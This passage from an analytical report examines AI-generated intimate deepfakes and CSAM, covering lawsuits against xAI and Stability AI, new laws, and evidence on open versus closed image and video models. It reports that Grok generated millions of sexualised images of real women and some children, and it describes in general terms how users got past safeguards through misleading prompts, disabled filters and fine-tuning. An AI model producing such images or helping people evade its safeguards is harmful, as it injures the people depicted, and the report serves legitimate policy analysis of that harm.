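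The amendment also added two plaintiffs who allege that men used Grok itself, not a third-party app. One says her stepfather made about 7,000 sexual images from a single photo of her at age 11. xAI reported him to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports. However, Lieff Cabraser say the report contained only the original photo and no internet address that could help to locate him, and that xAI did not respond to investigators' repeated requests. If that is right, xAI failed to hand over the records that make a closed model easier to police.

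Stability AI has no such records for copies of its model that run on other people's computers. It also did not generate the images on its own servers, so the theory that the developer is the producer fits it poorly. The accusations concern what the company did before it released the weights. CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands* reports allegations that Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1.0 knowing that its training data included CSAM, and that it put stronger safeguards into version 2.0 but weakened them after users complained. The lawyers say this contributed to the growth of nudify apps built on its models.

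Outside sources support parts of this account. A Stanford study in 2023 found CSAM in the dataset, though that doesn't show what the company knew in 2022. NPR cites reporting from November 2022 that Stability AI had filtered sexual material out of version 2's training data. It also cites an academic paper that found version 2 much less popular than the models before and after it. The paper also found that a later model produced a higher proportion of sexual content. If the company dropped a working safeguard because customers disliked it, that would be strong evidence of carelessness.

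Causation will be harder to prove. The first version was already in circulation, and keeping the filter in every later model would not have removed it. The plaintiffs would presumably have to show that their images came from a model that Stability AI could have made safer, and that the app's developer would not have used another model instead. They would also have to account for changes other people made to the model after its release.

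Stability AI told NPR that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority is "categorically wrong", and that it has "implemented robust safeguards". NPR's account includes no response to the claim about version 2. xAI, which changed its name to SpaceXAI in July, did not answer NPR or CyberScoop, but a separate lawsuit suggests that it blames users. According to Riverfront Times' *Grok User Taken to Court for Creating CSAM*, the company has sued a South Carolina man, alleging that he used misleading prompts to get round Grok's safeguards.

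The class action is still at an early stage. *Two firms take on AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that in late August 2026 two law firms were asking to lead litigation in San José over AI-generated CSAM. No court is known to have ruled on whether either developer is liable.

A separate proposed class action over Grok, filed in January 2026, has progressed further procedurally. Three of its four plaintiffs are X users who say that Grok altered photos they had posted there. KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* says xAI tried to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and move it to Texas, relying on X's terms of service. The judge refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

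### Where recent laws place the duty

Legislators have begun to write laws specifically for this problem, so prosecutors don't have to stretch older laws on distribution. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, even if the image is computer-generated. It also requires platforms that carry users' posts to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. The Act does not prohibit making an image in private, selling an undressing tool or releasing a model's weights.

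The United Kingdom also targets steps that come before an image is shared. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created offences of making a fake intimate image of an adult without consent and of asking somebody else to make one. The second offence fits people who post requests on 4chan. In December 2025 the government also announced a ban on creating and supplying nudification tools, aimed at the services themselves.

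Whether a ban on tools covers model weights depends on how it defines a tool. The UK's Crime and Policing Bill included a parallel offence on CSAM generators, which covered programs and electronic information "made or adapted" for creating the material. A LoRA trained for that purpose would fit this definition, while a general-purpose base model probably would not. Under this approach, someone who adapts a model for abuse is liable, but the developer of the original model is not.

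The European Union's ban on nudify tools is in the AI Act's list of prohibited practices, which generally applies to anyone who puts an AI system on the market, brings it into service or uses it. The Act exempts free and open-source systems from many of its rules but not from these prohibitions, so an operator could not avoid the ban by publishing its undressing app as open source. But the Act distinguishes a complete system from the model inside it, so releasing a general-purpose model's weights is probably outside the ban.

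Minnesota has also banned nudify apps, according to Lieff Cabraser's *Mark P. Chalos Featured on FOX13 Memphis Discussing xAI Grok Child Safety* (2026). The bill state legislators considered in 2025 targeted whoever runs the website, app or software, with civil penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful "access, download, or use". Because that wording includes downloads, a platform that hosts open models might be liable for letting people in Minnesota download an undressing model, even if the platform never generated a picture itself. xAI, which sells a general-purpose model, is challenging the Minnesota law. A ban based on what a tool can do, rather than what its maker advertises, could apply to Grok as well as to a site that promises to undress anyone.

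## Open and closed models compared

Judging how far the harm depends on open weights means asking whether the abuse would exist without them, whether there would be as much of it, and whether anyone can still reduce it now that developers can't recall downloaded copies.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of open models as the harm that deliberate misuse of them adds to what people could already do with closed models or older technology. The size of this risk therefore depends on the baseline. An open image model adds a great deal of risk compared with cutting and pasting magazine photos by hand, but much less compared with a closed tool that generates nude images of anybody on request.

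To measure the marginal risk of open models, an analyst must first describe the threat, and the risk and defences that would exist without those models. The analyst must then show what risk open models add and how hard it is to defend against, and state the uncertainties and assumptions behind the estimate. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. They judged that one of the six, Graphika's 2023 report, left out existing defences and its own uncertainties.

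Their own preliminary analysis nonetheless found "considerable marginal risk" for NCII. People can fine-tune an open model to depict a specific person, share the result with someone who has no technical skill, and remove any guardrails. Many image models also run on a laptop or phone. Several of them worked for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, so they had no obvious motive to exaggerate the risk. But they relied on reported incidents and did not quantify the added harm. They also warned against assuming that closed models are safer, and the Grok case supported that warning two years later.

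### Would the abuse exist anyway?

People were making NCII with AI before anyone released an open diffusion model. They used DeepNude, for example, and Kapoor and colleagues cite a Telegram bot that had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women by 2020.

Deepfake abuse before 2022 is good evidence that abusers did not need Stable Diffusion, but weaker evidence that the abuse would exist without open software. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) attribute the growth of the older tools partly to programs that online communities wrote and released openly. The code-sharing site GitHub hosted a leading face-swap program and versions of DeepNude.

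### DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion 1

OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, four months before Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 1. Both models could turn a short description into a nearly photorealistic picture, but the companies took very different precautions. OpenAI kept the weights on its own servers and filtered explicit pictures out of the training data. It blocked prompts that contained explicit terms or celebrities' names, checked the finished images, made users register and suspended suspicious accounts. Stability AI released its model with a licence, a user agreement and a filter for explicit output. It could not enforce the licence on people who downloaded the model, and they could switch the filter off. Stable Diffusion's training data also contained a substantial amount of explicit material.

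Researchers got some explicit images out of DALL-E 2, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used it to make NCII at scale. Communities devoted to NCII formed around Stable Diffusion within months, at first mostly making pictures of celebrities. In September 2022, a new fine-tuning method let people personalise a model with three to five photos of someone, and volunteers added explicit fine-tunes and simple interfaces. Outsiders could do none of this with DALL-E 2 because they did not have its weights.

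This is good evidence that a closed, carefully guarded model can be kept out of the deepfake trade. It can't show how much of the difference came from the closed weights, because OpenAI had also cleaned the training data. Some misuse may have gone unnoticed, since nobody outside OpenAI can read its logs, but misuse on the scale of Stable Diffusion's would probably have surfaced on the forums that researchers watch.

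### Filtering an open model: Stable Diffusion 2

Stable Diffusion 2.0 helps to separate the effect of openness from the effect of training data. Stability AI released it in November 2022 as an open model, like the previous version, but had used an automated filter to remove adult content from its training pictures. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai for models built on each version and found 37,075 explicit models for 1.x and 186 for 2.x, a 199-fold difference, which they present as a success for filtering.

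Most of that gap comes from how little people used 2.x at all. The paper also gives the ratio of explicit to safe models for each version, which lets readers estimate how many safe models there were.

| | Explicit models | Explicit models per safe model | Safe models (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 | about 75,700 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 | about 930 |
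| Gap | 199-fold | about 2.5-fold | about 81-fold |

People had made 49 explicit models for every 100 safe ones from 1.x, and 20 for every 100 from 2.x. Relative to safe use, the gap is about 2.5-fold. The remaining factor of 81 is the difference in overall popularity.

The filter may have caused 2.0's low popularity. One Reddit user wrote that people had abandoned 2.0 because it could not make explicit content. If those people were also the volunteers who built fine-tunes and interfaces, their departure would have reduced the number of safe models too, and the 2.5-fold figure would understate the filter's effect. But another user complained that 2.0 was also poor at celebrities and artists, which would put off many people with no interest in pornography. The true effect is probably between 2.5-fold and 199-fold, and these counts can't narrow that range.

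They also can't show that filtering reduced total abuse, because anyone disappointed by 2.0 could go back to 1.x. If the first version had been filtered, they wouldn't have had that option. Kamachee and colleagues describe the filter as reducing explicit use "without eliminating broader capabilities", but an 81-fold drop in safe models suggests that ordinary users weren't satisfied either. A developer that loses most of its users to its own previous release has little commercial reason to filter the next one.

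### Wan and the open video models

Open video models reached a similar point in 2025. Kamachee and colleagues searched explicit and non-explicit communities for the names of the ten families of open video models most downloaded from Hugging Face. Wan 2.x, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 40% of the hits on three explicit Reddit forums and 16% on three non-explicit ones. On Civitai and a site that archives its models, Wan accounted for 62% of explicit hits and 41% of non-explicit ones.

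The pattern almost disappears for finished videos on Civitai, where Wan accounted for 94% of the explicit videos and 91% of the others.

Search hits are a rough proxy for harm. A post that mentions Wan may be a question or a complaint, and an explicit video may show an invented person. The method is also of little use for studying closed models, because Civitai's catalogue consists of models people can download. Cui and colleagues provide a more direct measure of harm, estimating that two-thirds of the videos on a 4chan board were made with Wan. They found that Wan's share was higher for videos of private individuals (70.7%) than of celebrities (61.0%). Wan can animate a single photo, so a user doesn't need the collection of pictures that a likeness model requires.

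Wan also weakens the case, drawn from Stable Diffusion 2, for filtering training data. Alibaba reported filtering inappropriate content from all of Wan's training data, but people still use the model to make explicit videos. Either the filter was weak or later fine-tuning undid its effect. Alibaba published no details of the filter and did not reply when Kamachee and colleagues asked for them.

### Grok

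Grok's weights are closed, but in the winter of 2025–26 people used it to sexualise photos on a scale that nobody had previously recorded for a single tool. xAI had already been warned. According to Digital Camera World's *The internet is calling out Grok for nudifying photos*, an investigation in May 2025 found Grok answering requests such as "remove her clothes" with public pictures, and Grok then began to refuse such requests. At the end of 2025, X added a button that let users edit any photo on the site with Grok.

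Use of Grok surged on 31 December, when Elon Musk posted a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, an analysis for *The New York Times*, that Grok's public account posted more than 4.4 million images over the next nine days, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before. They ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to find women and one to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women.

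The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group that studies online abuse, produced a higher estimate. It classed 12,995 (65%) of a random sample of 20,000 images from an 11-day period as sexualised. Applying that share to all 4.6 million images gives about 3 million, according to the table reproduced in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. CCDH's total covers two more days and includes men and children. Its estimate of 23,338 images of children is based on 101 images in the sample, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

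Neither total is a count of fake nudes. CCDH included anyone in underwear or swimwear, so Musk's bikini picture would count. Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH also did not look at the prompts or original photos, or determine consent. Some of the pictures will have shown invented people, or users who had edited photos of themselves. Nudify services do sell fake nudes, but researchers have counted their visitors and not their output, so no comparable figure exists.

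Even if only a tenth of the *Times*'s 1.8 million images were edits of real women who had not agreed to them, that would be 180,000 images in nine days. This is over seven times what Cui and colleagues found on 4chan in 41 days, though the 4chan material was generally more explicit. Grok was easy to use and gave its users an audience. ISD found that people typically posted their requests as replies to pictures women had shared themselves, so a woman could find the result under her own photo.

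X limited image generation on the site to paying users on 8 January, which significantly reduced the number of images. The following week it announced that Grok's account would no longer produce pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then did not respond to most requests for bikinis, but still made pictures of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. By the spring it appeared to have stopped complying on X, according to ISD. Users still made over 33,000 requests in February and 15,000 in March. The fall is consistent with people giving up when a tool stops working, though press attention had also faded.

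The January restrictions did not cover Grok's separate app and website, where users could still make sexual content in private. On 23 November 2026 the attorneys general of Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI in February (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026). According to Popular AI's *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (2026), Virginia alleges that people could still make abusive images after X introduced the paywall, and its investigators got inconsistent results shortly before the suit. X's safety team says that users deliberately got around the safeguards and that the company has since tightened them.

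The owner of a closed tool can change it for every user within days if it chooses to, which Stability AI could never do with Stable Diffusion 1. xAI fixed this problem in May 2025, but a new feature had brought it back by the end of the year. Restricting the tool also doesn't remove images that have already been shared. On 15 January, 29% of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible on X, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*. In late March, ISD could still find sexualised Grok images from December.

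Anyone blocked from making intimate deepfakes with Grok in January had other options, including the undressing apps that the Tech Transparency Project found in Apple's and Google's app stores that month.

### Which models the paid services run

The best way to test how much the trade depends on open weights would be to find out which models nudify services run. No published study appears to have done this for a representative set of services.

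Cui and colleagues could not use detection software to attribute the undressing edits in their collection, the main product of nudify services, to any model. Most of each picture was still the real photo, so the detector often classified it as genuine. Their figure for the Stable Diffusion family covers only wholly generated scenes. Flux accounted for another 15.3% of these scenes, and other models for about four in ten.

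Closed models are sometimes used. The 4chan users linked to Grok and Meta AI alongside dedicated nudify sites, although Cui and colleagues saw only a few cases of people tricking a restricted general-purpose tool into complying. The Tennessee class action alleges that a phone app ran on Grok, but this has not been proven. Operators have good reasons to prefer open weights, since no supplier can read their logs or cut them off. It is plausible that most services use them, but this is an inference from incentives. Courts or police with access to an operator's servers could settle the question.

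### Are safeguards futile now?

Some people think it is too late for safeguards to matter, because Stable Diffusion 1 and Wan are already on many hard drives. They argue that if one company filters its next model, abusers will keep using the old one or switch to a competitor's, and the filter will inconvenience honest users without protecting anyone.

Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument and reply that small obstacles deter casual users. They cite research finding that legal sales rose by 11–14% when search engines removed links to pirated copies, even though determined people could still find them. Many people who make NCII are teenagers, who may not persist for long. Kamachee and colleagues also say that early releases influence later models. Developers kept training models on the dataset behind Stable Diffusion until its owners cleaned it in August 2024,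 and many of those models are still in common use.

The reply is convincing for people who would have to run a model themselves, but less so for customers of nudify services, who never handle the weights. An operator who overcomes the obstacle once can then serve thousands of people. Medeiros, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Resource Sharing Practices*, studied more than 280,000 comments on 4chan and 78,000 posts and comments on Reddit from June to November 2025, and found this split between using commercial services and running models. On Reddit, promoters directed curious users to commercial apps and earned commission through referral links. On 4chan, experienced users disliked the commercial apps and taught newcomers to run open models at home. Users mentioned the most popular nudifying model 1,049 times on 4chan and 18 times on Reddit.

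A filter in a new open model would do little about still images, because operators can keep making them with the models they already have. Stopping their customers requires obstacles in app stores, search results and payment systems. Filters could matter more for video and newer editing tools, where abusers depend on each new release for better results. The lessons on 4chan weaken even this effect, because they help beginners get past the difficulties meant to deter them.

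Developers have also put little effort into safeguards. Of the ten developers of video models that Kamachee and colleagues reviewed, four mentioned filtering their training data, and none reported testing whether fine-tuning could restore a model's ability to produce explicit content. Stronger methods are in development. Kamachee and colleagues describe one that lets a model resist up to 2,500 steps of further training on explicit pictures but still learn from harmless ones. A determined person could presumably keep training beyond that point, and most methods of this kind fail sooner.

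### The case for open models

Defenders of open models can accept all of this and still argue that the same freedom has large benefits elsewhere, as Kapoor and colleagues do in detail. The developer of a closed model decides alone what everyone may make with it. With open weights, a hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' data to anyone else, and a small company can build on a model it could never have afforded to train. Scientists can repeat an experiment years later because no company can withdraw the model.

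Outsiders can also examine an open model for faults, especially when the developer has published the training data. Researchers were able to find child abuse material in the data behind Stable Diffusion because that dataset was public. They can't check the data xAI used to train Grok in the same way.

Kamachee and colleagues accept much of this. They say that open models are not necessarily harmful on balance, and they do not propose a ban. Instead, they ask developers to filter training data, test models against fine-tuning and release them in stages. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a group that releases open models, is an author of both papers. Filtering explicit pictures out of the training data would preserve most of the benefits of open models, though artists who work with nudes and adults who make explicit material consensually would lose something.

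Kapoor and colleagues think a crackdown on models fine-tuned for non-consensual intimate imagery is both feasible and warranted. They would leave base models alone, because they consider it generally infeasible to stop the spread of base models that run on a phone. Civitai's ban on models of real people roughly matched this approach.
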